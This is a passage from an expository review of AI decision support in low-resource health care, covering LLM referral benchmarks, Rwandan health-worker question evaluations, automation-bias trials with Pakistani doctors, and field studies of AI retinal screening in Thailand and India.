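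LLMs can give reasons for their advice, and a programme can tell them which drugs and tests a clinic has. Without this information, they may give advice that assumes advanced health care, according to *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025). Someone also has to keep the list of drugs up to date, which is difficult in a clinic where the stock changes every week.

Whether a clinic should refer a patient depends partly on the nearest hospital. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) gave three LLMs 200 invented fever cases modelled on patients at Nigerian health centres. Their employer, Iyawo Health, runs a clinical AI service in such centres, so they have an interest in the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended immediate hospital referral for all 100 emergencies, but it also recommended referring 19 of the 40 patients the clinic could have treated. Llama 3.1 8B,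 a much smaller model, recommended referring only 2 of those 40, but it recommended a less urgent referral for 77 of the 100 emergencies.

A hospital with spare beds can absorb needless referrals, though the patients still pay for the journey. In a full hospital, needless referrals may delay care for someone who is dying. When Gabriel and Olawuyi weighted the errors for a system short of hospital capacity, the small model scored best. That model delays three emergencies in four, which suggests that the weights, which the researchers chose themselves, are wrong. Even so, a system short of capacity does face a trade-off between needless referrals and delayed emergencies.

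Price admitted in 2019 that he couldn't point to a case in which contextual bias had harmed anyone. Accuracy studies since then are relevant mainly to his claim about patients and data, and much less to his claim about treatment.

### How errors go unnoticed

The usual answer to all these problems is that a person makes the final decision. Price gives four reasons why this may not help:

- The person may not know the right answer either.
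- She may defer to the software even when she has reason to doubt it. This is automation bias, which experiments have measured.
- She may lose the relevant skill after years of relying on the tool.
- There may be no qualified person at all, which he considers the most serious problem.

Where there is a laboratory, a second test clears most of the 99 healthy villagers with positive results. Without one, all 99 may start treatment, and those who feel well months later will seem to be treatment successes. A second reader could have questioned some of the images, but the programme may not have one.

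A missed case is even harder to notice, because a patient whom the tool wrongly clears may never return to the clinic. Staff can't judge the tool by the patients they see again, because those patients are a biased sample.

Clinics also need a baseline to judge an AI tool's effect. Suppose six children with pneumonia died at a clinic this year, after it adopted a tool. If nobody counted such deaths before, the staff can't say whether six is an improvement. Even with an earlier count, the numbers at one clinic are usually too small to distinguish a faulty tool from bad luck.

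A system can learn from its mistakes only if someone records the outcomes and sends them back. For this reason, Price calls the improvement that developers often promise as a system sees more patients an illusory safeguard in poor settings. *Validation is not enough* argues that passing a test before deployment isn't sufficient either, because clinical practice and record-keeping change afterwards.

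Finding an error may not lead to a correction. Krones and colleagues cite a hospital in Ecuador that kept using a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 from CT scans, despite its mixed performance, because it had no alternative. This may have been the right decision, but poor results alone won't always lead a hospital to stop using a tool. Patients also seldom press for corrections. Alami and colleagues suggest that people who feel lucky to get any care may be unable to complain about its quality.

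In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2024) propose making US hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries, including those involving AI, as long as the hospitals get the information they need to adapt and monitor the tools. This might work for a hospital with a legal department and an insurer, but a health post that borrowed the software from a charity has neither.

### One model in many clinics

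Alami and colleagues point out that a clinician's mistake affects a limited number of patients, while a mistake in an AI system can affect many at once. This matters even if the AI makes fewer mistakes overall.

Suppose two nurses each misread a certain kind of rash 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both get it wrong in only 1% of cases, and when they disagree, someone has a reason to look again. If both instead ask the same AI model, and it misreads the rash 10% of the time, the second opinion adds almost nothing. A patient who travels to another district can get the same wrong answer there, and it will look like confirmation.

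A model's mistakes can also affect the same group of people in every clinic that uses it, such as patients with dark skin if it reads their rashes poorly. Nurses have different blind spots, so a patient whom one nurse misjudges may do better with another.

Uniformity also has an advantage, because correcting one shared model is easier than retraining a hundred nurses. This depends on somebody collecting and reviewing outcomes from all the clinics. Staff won't notice a pattern in an error their clinic sees once a year, but a hundred such cases in one database may make it obvious. Without that review, the same mistake can continue for years.

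### A worked example

In an invented example, a tool gives harmful advice 50 times per 1,000 patients. Staff follow 60% of it, which leads to 30 harms if no one reviews the advice. A reviewer who catches 70% of these before they reach the patient reduces the number to 9. The tool also prevents 40 harms that would have happened without it, so the net benefit is 31 harms prevented with the reviewer and 10 without.

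As a formula:

net gain = harms prevented − (harmful advice × share adopted × share the reviewer misses)

Without a reviewer the share missed is 1, so the tool does more harm than good once it prevents fewer than 30 harms. With the reviewer this happens only below 9. Changing the numbers shows what matters most:

| Invented case, per 1,000 patients | Net gain with reviewer | Net gain without reviewer |
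|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 31 | 10 |
| Tool prevents 25 harms instead of 40 | 16 | −5 |
| Harmful advice doubles to 100 | 22 | −20 |
| Very poor existing care, so tool prevents 150 harms | 141 | 120 |
| Harmful advice falls to 5, and reviewer wrongly blocks 10% of the good advice | 35 | 37 |

The case with doubled errors shows why critics worry about distribution shift and the loss of the reviewer occurring together. Distribution shift alone lowers the gain from 31 to 22, and losing the reviewer alone lowers it from 31 to 10, but both together make the tool harmful.

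In the last case, the tool is so accurate that the reviewer makes things worse, preventing about two harms but causing four by rejecting good advice. Price also notes in a footnote that constant second-guessing lowers the quality of care if a system outperforms the average practitioner. Requiring review in such cases would be a mistake, at least with the reviewers available.

The conclusion also reverses where existing care is very poor. If patients would otherwise get no care, the tool may prevent so much harm that it is worth having even without the reviewer, though she would still save 21 people from harm. Price himself warns against rejecting an imperfect tool when the status quo is worse.

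The model counts every harm equally, although a missed case of meningitis is far worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics. It also assumes that the worker would have avoided all 30 harms without the tool. If she would have made the same mistake in 20 of those cases, the tool caused only 10. Except in the last case, the model also assumes that review takes no time away from other care. A nurse who reviews 1,000 consultations prevents 21 harms, but she might prevent more by seeing patients herself.

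The biggest difficulty in practice is that staff at a clinic with thin oversight don't know any of these numbers, so a net gain of 10 could look the same to them as a net loss of 20.

### Losing the ability to check

The model also treats the staff's judgement as fixed, but years of using the tool could change it. The legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau, whose work Price draws on, argue that the threat of malpractice suits pushes doctors to rely on AI as it improves. Doctors would then get less practice at the tasks the AI performs and have less reason to train in them, until few could do them well or judge whether the AI does. Alami and colleagues expect a similar loss of clinical skills, critical thinking and local practices such as community health work.

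In the worked example, suppose that staff come to adopt 80% of the harmful advice and the reviewer, who also uses the tool every day, catches only 40%. The number of remaining harms rises from 9 to 24, although the software hasn't changed. The clinic is also less prepared for a power cut or a loss of funding than it was before it had the tool.

The mechanism is plausible, but neither Price nor Alami and colleagues measured it. A proper test would have the same workers assess patients without the tool, before they first use it and again a year or two later, and compare them with workers who never had it. The result would probably depend on the task. A nurse who has never read an X-ray has no skill at it to lose, and a tool that explains its advice might teach her something. The worry is more serious for tasks that frontline workers already do themselves, such as counting a child's breaths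 and deciding whether she needs to go to hospital that night.

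## Controlled tests of AI answers and of the staff who check them

The worked example in the previous section depended on how often a tool gives harmful advice and how often a reviewer misses it. Researchers can use prepared cases to estimate both rates without putting patients at risk. They test a model by giving it descriptions of patients and asking experts to grade its answers. To test the staff, they mix wrong answers in with right ones and see who notices the errors.

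### Questions from Rwandan health workers

Researchers used to test medical LLMs mostly on exam questions, often American ones. AfriMed-QA, released in 2024, was the first large set of African medical questions. Models performed differently on these than on questions from the American licensing exam, probably in part because diseases and health systems differ. AfriMed-QA includes open-ended questions, but its multiple-choice questions always list the right answer among the options, so they can test whether a model has some medical knowledge but not whether it would mention the important thing unprompted. AfriMed-QA is also in English, so it can't test how well a model answers in the other languages that many health workers speak.

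In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions about the kinds of patients they see. The workers spent a day learning a format in which they described the patient, the relevant history, what they thought was wrong and what they had done, and then asked their question. Over three weeks they submitted 7,143 voice recordings in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. Nurses rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, lacked necessary information or didn't follow the format. Of the remaining 5,609, 1,133 were about malaria and 802 about mothers and newborns.

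Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses wrote answers, as they might for a telephone advice service if one existed. Five LLMs answered the same questions. Six senior doctors then graded the answers to a random sample of 524, giving each answer one to five points on 11 scales:

- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- accuracy of the medical knowledge
- logical reasoning
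- absence of irrelevant content
- absence of important omissions
- how severe any harm from following the advice could be
- how likely such harm would be
- clarity
- understanding of conditions in Rwanda
- absence of demographic bias

Two doctors graded each answer separately and then discussed any scores that were more than a point apart. They couldn't settle their differences on 18 questions, which left 506 for the analysis.

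Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, averaging 4.49 and 4.48. On the questions in English, OpenAI's o3-mini was close behind at 4.49, while DeepSeek R1 scored 4.16 and the open-source Meditron-70B scored 3.99. Rutunda and colleagues report that all five models beat the local clinicians on every scale. Gemini-2 led the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, so the practitioners must have scored about 3.7. Newer models have since replaced all five and would probably do better.

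The clinicians' main weakness was leaving things out. General practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for avoiding important omissions, and the nurses' scores were similar. In one published example, a health worker asked how to help a 52-year-old woman, weighing only 38 kilograms, who had been speaking loudly during a discussion to commemorate the 1994 genocide. The clinician answered in a few lines that she might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist. Gemini-2 gave a page of advice, including breathing exercises, ways to listen without pressing her, places to refer her and a suggestion to find out whether she had enough to eat.

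Gemini-2's answer is better in most respects, and the clinician ignored the woman's weight. But a worker sitting beside someone in distress may not have time to read a page. The evaluators seemed to favour long, structured answers, and the difference in style would have made it easy to guess which answers came from a machine. Some of the 0.83-point lead may therefore reflect a preference for thoroughness that a busy health worker doesn't share.

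The health worker's own judgement is the comparator that matters most, more than the clinicians, because it is her usual alternative to the LLM where no advice service exists. The recordings included that judgement, since workers were asked to say what they had thought and done. If the evaluators had graded it too, the study would have come much closer to measuring how much an LLM improves on the care these patients actually get.

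### Averages and rare dangerous answers

An average score is also a poor guide to a model's worst answers. Suppose one model scores 4.5 on each of 500 questions, while another scores 4.6 on 490 and 1 on the other ten. The second model has the higher average, 4.53, although ten of its answers could be dangerous. The two harm scales help, but averaging harm scores can hide rare, very harmful answers in the same way. Rutunda and colleagues have published the individual scores for the graded questions, so anyone can count the very low ones. For a health ministry choosing a tool, that count should matter more than whether Gemini-2 beat GPT-4o by a hundredth of a point.

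LLMs' mistakes aren't reliably confined to questions that look difficult, so a worker can't safely trust the answers to questions that look easy. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that seem simpler. A supervisor who checks only the complicated cases could miss a basic mistake in a routine one.

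In the Rwandan study, having a person assess an LLM's answer cost far more than producing it, which makes reading every answer an expensive remedy. An answer cost about a third of a US cent in English and slightly more in Kinyarwanda, while evaluators received $9.17 per assessment. General practitioners received $5.43 per answer and nurses $3.80, though Rutunda and colleagues think these consulting fees overstate the normal cost.

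If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, and checking an answer cost only a tenth of what the evaluators received, checking every answer would cost more than $13 million a year. Producing the answers would cost roughly $66,000 at the study's prices. Rutunda and colleagues conclude that such a service can't rely on expert review for oversight, and they call for automated checks. Reviewing a sample of one answer in a hundred would be cheaper, at about $140,000 a year on the same assumptions. It should reveal a common fault, but would protect few of the patients whose answers nobody read.

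### What happened in Kinyarwanda

The evaluators assessed 108 of the 524 questions entirely in Kinyarwanda, and 105 of these remained in the analysis. Meditron-70B gave no usable answers. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than they did in English, but still scored higher than the clinicians. Kinyarwanda has much less digital text than English, so this small loss suggests that LLMs can be useful outside the major languages.

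The loss could be somewhat larger or smaller than 0.15, because the Kinyarwanda questions were a different random sample from the English ones. A more serious concern is that the models received cleaner text than a health worker could supply. Software transcribed each recording, and nurses and professional linguists then corrected the transcript against the audio. A health worker calling a phone service would have no linguist to correct the transcript. If the software misheard a child's age, the LLM might give advice suited to a child of a different age, and nobody on the call would know why the advice was wrong.

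The translations suggest how much this tidying might matter. The researchers first used a tool made by Digital Umuganda, the Rwandan technology company that took part in the study. The linguists left 586 of its 2,784 English translations (21%) unchanged. After the researchers switched to GPT-4o, the linguists accepted 2,711 of the remaining translations, which numbered roughly 2,825 (about 96%). GPT-4o was probably a much better translator, but fluent text is also easier to approve without close reading, so some of the improvement could come from less careful checking. Supervisors reread a tenth of each linguist's work, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

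A service could instead translate each question into English, give it to the model and translate the answer back. Earlier research found that models do better with high-quality English translations than with the original text in a less widely used language. Rutunda and colleagues think that for many uses the gain wouldn't justify the extra cost and delay. Their result may not carry over to a language without Kinyarwanda's advantages, which include a local company that builds speech and translation software for it.

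### Doctors with and without an LLM

These tests assess only the AI's answer, but with decision support a person still has to use it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), has led randomised trials of how doctors in Pakistan use AI answers.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 licensed doctors first had training on AI. According to LUMS, the training lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctors to use either GPT-4o and ordinary online resources or the ordinary resources alone. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Experts graded the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

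Fifty-eight doctors finished the study. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, and those without it scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case. GPT-4o's advice included any mistakes the model naturally makes, so the measured gain already accounts for their effect on the doctors' scores.

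Both groups of doctors in the trial had AI training, so the difference between them measures the effect of access to GPT-4o. To measure the effect of the training, the researchers would also have needed untrained doctors with GPT-4o. The trial therefore didn't test its abstract's conclusion that doctors critically need AI education.

An earlier American trial by Goh and colleagues gives indirect support for training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the trial's 50 doctors, working through complex cases, had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps the Pakistani doctors gained more because they had learned to use the tool. But they also had far more room to improve, as their colleagues without it scored only 43%. These trials can't separate the two explanations, but if the second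 is the main one, it supports the argument that AI helps most where existing care is weakest.

In both countries the model did better alone than with a doctor. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the Pakistani doctors who used it. But according to LUMS, doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi says these involved red flags, the warning signs of serious illness, and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. A doctor who slightly worsens many routine answers but catches a few emergencies could lower the average score and still save lives. Scoring that weights every case equally can't show whether that happened.

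### Errors planted in the advice

A second Pakistani trial tested more directly whether doctors catch mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with the same amount of training had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which were unaltered for half of the doctors. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

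The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice made the right first choice in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

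The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias. That is plausible, but they compared doctors given bad advice with doctors given good advice. A doctor who noticed the error and ignored the AI would still have lacked the help the other group received. In the first trial, doctors without an LLM scored only 43%. The doctors were different and the cases may have been too, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some doctors with flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have alone.

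The trial shows that the quality of AI advice still affects doctors who have had 20 hours of training, but it leaves open whether the flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. A third group with no AI advice would settle this. So would a count of how many doctors gave the planted wrong diagnosis as their own, since few would arrive at it by chance.

The 14 points also shouldn't be subtracted from the benefit in the first trial, because the doctors who saw errors in the second trial got wrong recommendations half the time, and nobody should deploy a tool that bad. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong and each wrong one caused a 28-point loss, the average loss would be only 1.4 points. Patients whose doctors got a wrong recommendation would still face the full 28-point loss, but doctors who are easily misled can do better overall with the tool.

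### Warning doctors when to be careful

The next trial tested whether warnings could reduce the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw two kinds of warning. One stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. The other showed a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three LLMs from different families.

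Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A gain of that size would be worthwhile, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. Since the doctors saw both warnings together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it marks the particular answers that need care, whereas a general accuracy figure is the same for every answer.

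Planted errors may make this kind of warning look more effective than it is. The researchers created the errors by altering the recommendations, so other LLMs that can produce the right answer can easily flag them. Other models are more likely to share a model's natural mistakes, because companies train them on much of the same text. All three could then give a green light to the same wrong answer, and a doctor who had been uneasy might stop worrying. The same trial with naturally occurring errors would be a much harder test.

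### Less experienced readers and health workers

The Pakistani participants were all qualified doctors. Many frontline workers have much less training, and there is less evidence about them. In an older experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that appeared to come from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists but misled inexperienced ones more, which suggests that experience matters.

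If this pattern holds outside breast imaging, a planted error should be more dangerous in a district hospital where a junior doctor reads the X-rays. The experiment tested only mammogram readers, none of them comparable to a nurse with a few days' training in imaging, so applying the result to her is a guess, though a reasonable one. She also has more to gain from a correct suggestion than an expert does, so whether she is the right person to give the tool to depends on the size of each effect.

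India's more than one million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) have even less training than the radiologists. They are local women who give basic care and advice in their own villages after two to four weeks of training. *Optimizing human-centered AI for healthcare in the Global South* (Okolo, 2022) describes an ethnographic study by Okolo and colleagues as the first to directly examine what community health workers know and think about AI. The study predates today's LLMs. The ASHAs knew little about AI but were fairly receptive to it, and they often treated its output as infallible, according to a study of ASHAs by Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026).

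Okolo and others later showed ASHAs simple visual explanations of an AI system's diagnostic predictions, and misinterpretation was widespread. Such explanations are meant to let workers judge the software's reasons, but this finding weakens the case that they can make up for a missing supervisor. A misread explanation may even be worse than none, because it can leave a worker more confident in a wrong answer.

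Sehgal and colleagues describe a later study in which Wadhwa and colleagues gave ASHAs imagined cases and health information from an LLM chatbot, presented either as a story or as plain facts. The ASHAs preferred the stories, but in the more ambiguous cases the stories led them to rely on the chatbot uncritically. So if a developer picks the version that users prefer, users may question its answers less, and satisfaction surveys wouldn't reveal this.

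These studies cover attitudes and imagined cases, so they don't show how often ASHAs would follow harmful advice with a patient. They also don't show that ASHAs are unusually credulous. The trained doctors in Pakistan also did worse when given bad advice, and nobody has given both groups the same test.

Sehgal and colleagues found another risk when they let 20 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan try a chatbot meant for practising difficult conversations about family planning. Several suggested other uses, such as asking it clinical questions or playing its voice to a patient's relatives. These ideas are sensible for people with few other resources, but a developer who had tested the chatbot only for practice conversations would have no evidence that its clinical answers were safe, and might not learn that anyone was relying on them.

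### What a prepared case leaves out

A written case already contains the facts that a health worker has to get from a patient. It may state that a child is breathing fast, but in a clinic the health worker has to notice this, count the breaths and realise that the number matters. If she doesn't, the LLM won't have this information, and even a perfect model can give the wrong advice.

The Rwandan study was closer to practice than an exam because its questions came from health workers. But the workers had learned to include everything an expert would need, and the nurses discarded about a fifth of the recordings, partly because some lacked that information. The high scores therefore apply to the better-prepared callers. A live service would still answer the discarded questions, and a model may be most likely to guess on those.

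A good model could respond with questions about missing information. In the published example, Gemini-2's answer ended with a question about what resources the worker had in her community, but the test allowed only one question and one answer, so nobody replied. The test could therefore also have underrated the models. Rutunda and colleagues suggest that later studies use longer conversations. These would need a person who can answer the model's questions, and the results would depend on how well that person had examined and listened to the patient.

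Sehgal and colleagues' recordings of ASHAs show how hard it can be to listen. Before any interview, a member of a partner organisation telephoned each ASHA unannounced, posing as a woman who wanted advice on family planning. When the caller raised a social or practical worry, the ASHA most often left it unaddressed. She might return to the health risks, deny that there was a problem, promise unspecified help or list contraceptive methods with little explanation. Fewer replies addressed the worry. An ASHA who avoids discussing a woman's fear of her husband's reaction is unlikely to mention it when she asks an LLM for advice, so the LLM's answer could be medically correct but useless to the woman.

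Prepared cases are also tidier than real patients. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an experiment mainly with nurses, used fictional cases drafted by GPT-4. The researchers checked the cases for completeness and internal consistency, and a physician made sure that each diagnosis fitted the facts. A test needs such cases because nobody can mark the responses without an agreed answer. But as a comment in BMJ Future Health (2026) points out, real patients more often have symptoms that point to several diagnoses, along with some that fit none. Much of a doctor's work is deciding what to investigate now and what to leave for later. A model could be excellent at naming the disease in a finished description but poor at making those decisions.

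Tests of staff are artificial in other ways, which don't all bias the results in the same direction. The Pakistani doctors had about 12 minutes per case and no queue of patients. The planted-error trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists extended shifts and diminished vigilance among the things that could make doctors accept AI output uncritically, but a 75-minute session can't reproduce a long shift. Errors in a deployed tool should also be much rarer than three in six, and people tend to stop looking for mistakes they rarely find. The trial may therefore understate how many errors doctors would miss in practice.

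On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient can examine her, order a blood test, ask a colleague or tell her to come back tomorrow. Any of these could reveal that the AI was wrong, and the written cases allowed none of them. The trial may therefore overstate the danger in a hospital with a laboratory and a senior doctor on call. It is less likely to do so in a health post with neither, where the worker has little to go on except the patient's account and the AI's answer.

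Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that better answers in a test may also fail to help patients because health workers don't follow them. A worker may reject good advice because she doubts it or because the family can't pay for the journey to hospital. Researchers have since studied what staff do with an LLM's advice about real patients, using records from Kenyan clinics and a trial in Nigeria.

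## Field studies of AI image reading in screening programmes

AI systems that read medical images entered clinics several years before LLMs did, so researchers have followed some of them from tests on stored images into daily use. The best-documented example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The damage can cause blindness, but laser treatment or injections can often prevent blindness if a doctor finds the damage early. Chest X-ray software screens for tuberculosis in a similar way, but a laboratory can check its positive results within days.

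### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, only 200 of whom specialise in the retina. Half the ophthalmologists work in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 kilometres or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The national screening programme began in 2013 and aimed to screen 60% of patients. By 2019 it had never screened as many as half of them in a year, partly because it lacked people trained to read the photographs.

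Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested a Google algorithm on the programme's existing photographs of 7,517 patients. The algorithm detected 97% of the images with moderate or worse retinopathy. The programme's own graders, who were ophthalmologists in some regions and nurses or technicians in others, detected 73%. The graders raised slightly fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 98% against the algorithm's 96%. Their sensitivity ranged from 41% to 91% across regions, while the algorithm's never fell below 89%. This comparison is better than most because the graders were the people who did the programme's routine grading.

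Both sensitivities are probably too high. Retina specialists supplied the correct answers, but they mainly reviewed images on which the algorithm and the grader disagreed. If both missed the disease, the study usually counted both as right. The specialists also checked a 5% sample of the cases where the two agreed and found some of these shared mistakes. Extrapolating from that sample lowered the algorithm's estimated sensitivity to 86% and the graders' to 61%. The algorithm still detected more disease than the graders, but a health ministry relying on the original figure would expect it to miss 3% of diseased images, when the adjusted estimate is 14%.

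Google then put the system into 11 Thai clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use it and interviewed them. Previously, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Beede and colleagues found that replies typically took another one to two weeks. Many nurses could see that an eye was abnormal but couldn't judge how bad it was. The AI was supposed to give an answer in under ten minutes.

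The system often gave no result. The developers had designed it to reject poor photographs to avoid unreliable results, and the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they lost time trying to retake or edit them.

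The system also had to upload each photograph for analysis elsewhere, and several clinics had slow connections. The AI became the slowest part of the visit. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that staff could screen only ten in the first two hours, or one every 12 minutes.

The researchers responded by having eye specialists review the rejected photographs alongside the patient's records, and the clinics stopped referring all of these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some people a needless journey, but the clinics still depended on specialists, at least for the images the software couldn't handle.

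The nurses saw benefits too. One screened 1,000 patients on her own. Others hoped that the AI's results would back up their own readings when doctors dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one said. The account is more credible because Google's researchers reported so many problems with Google's own product. It explains how a tool can fail in a clinic, but interviews and observation at 11 sites can't show whether patients kept more of their sight.

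### Later results from Thailand and India

Better evidence on accuracy followed those two studies. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues' *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened at Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It seems to be the accuracy study that ran alongside Beede's visits. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy, so it did well in real clinics on the task it had learned. But regional retina specialists also reread every image as a precaution, so the result doesn't show how safe the system would have been without them.

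The sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, because of eye disease, poor eyesight or an unreadable photograph. If Thailand met its 60% target and referred patients at the same rate, about 850,000 people a year would need an eye examination. Each of the country's 1,500 ophthalmologists would have to see 11 of them a week on top of their other work, and those outside Bangkok would probably have to see far more. Reading the photographs faster could therefore leave patients waiting for a hospital examination instead of a grader's result.

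The most recent large study, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), drew a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom Google's system had screened. The system detected 97.0% of severe or worse retinopathy, with a specificity of 96.4%. It graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate. Brant and colleagues therefore put the rate of clinically important misses at zero, since a moderate grade still marks the patient as having significant disease. However, these patients might wait longer for an appointment than patients graded severe.

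Finding no misses in a sample doesn't rule out misses among all 600,000 people. If the sample contained 150 patients with severe disease, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2%. Even so, most AI tools in poor settings lack this kind of monitoring. The researchers had to review fewer than 1% of the patients, and they recommend that makers of all such algorithms do the same and publish the results. They also had help from Aravind, a large Indian eye hospital, and few health ministries have such a partner for every tool they buy.

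Google has since licensed the system to three companies. According to CRSToday Europe, they aim to provide 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. At that scale, a system with 96.4% specificity would wrongly grade roughly 200,000 people as having severe disease, although many of them would have milder disease that needed monitoring anyway.

### Unreadable photographs

A retinal camera sends light through the pupil and records what comes back. Drops that widen the pupil let in more light, but field workers in many countries can't use them. A small pupil leaves parts of the picture dark, and a cataract or an unsteady camera blurs it. If too little of the retina is visible, the software or a separate quality check marks the image as ungradable, and the patient needs another photograph, a human reader or a trip to an eye clinic.

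These problems are common with cheap portable equipment. Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, cite studies in which 70–76% of images from handheld cameras were readable without pupil-dilating drops and 90% with them. Table-top cameras also vary. Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, examined 19,408 images from the Thai programme, all taken without drops, and classed 21% as ungradable. The share was 43% for one old two-megapixel camera and 6% for a newer 12-megapixel model. Resolution can't fully explain the difference, because 22% of images from the camera with the most megapixels were ungradable. The clinics that used each camera also saw different patients.

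Leaving out unreadable images makes a tool look better than it is. The 2019 Thai study excluded about 15% of its images because the algorithm or the grader couldn't read them, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the algorithm's performance. Such exclusions also remove older patients disproportionately. In Srinivasan and colleagues' data, patients with unreadable images were 66 on average, compared with 58 for the others. Older people are more likely to have cataracts, and many have had diabetes for longer, which raises their risk of retinopathy.

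Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have retinopathy that needs treatment. The system can't read the photographs of 200 people, including 30 who are ill. It finds 63 of the other 70, so a study of readable images reports 90% sensitivity. It also raises false alarms for 29 of the 730 healthy people with readable images. The effect on patients depends on what the clinic does with the 200:

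| Invented example: what happens to the 200 | Ill people who reach a specialist | Healthy people referred |
|---|---|---|
| The study leaves them out | 63 of 70 (90%) | 29 |
| The clinic sends them home | 63 of 100 (63%) | 29 |
| The clinic refers them all, and all attend | 93 of 100 (93%) | 199 |
| The clinic refers them all, and half attend | 78 of 100 (78%) | 199 |

Referring everyone is the safest policy in theory, but it produces 292 referrals per 1,000 people, close to the rate in the Thai study, and about two-thirds of them are unnecessary. In the last row, the tool performs exactly as its makers promised, but 22 people with treatable disease don't reach a specialist, 15 of them because they don't make the journey.

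A study of house-to-house screening in India shows how poor the conditions for retinal photography can be. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022) tested a commercial system from Zeiss on photographs of 11,199 people. Briefly trained field workers took the photographs in people's homes with a handheld camera and without pupil-dilating drops. The developers, at the Singapore Eye Research Institute, had trained the algorithm on photographs taken through dilated pupils.

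The system detected only 63% of the eyes that human graders would have referred for retinopathy, and the graders would have referred only 30% of the eyes it flagged for that condition. It also gave a definite result for about 35% of the eyes that the graders considered unreadable. This is more worrying than a rejected photograph, because the field worker sees what looks like a valid result and has no reason to take another picture.

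Nunez do Rio and colleagues describe this as a worst case for the system. It received only photographs centred on one part of the retina, whereas the graders saw all the photographs the field worker had taken. The graders also agreed only moderately with each other. But the study's conditions are ordinary for community screening in India, so the poor result matters for anyone who plans to use the tool there.

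One remedy is to check the photograph while the patient is still present. Nderitu and colleagues trained a small model to classify images as readable or unreadable, which took 38 milliseconds per image. At the strictest of three threshold settings, the model accepted 8% of the images that an ophthalmologist had judged unreadable, but rejected 23% of the readable ones. At the most lenient setting, it accepted 22% of the unreadable images and rejected 8% of the readable ones.

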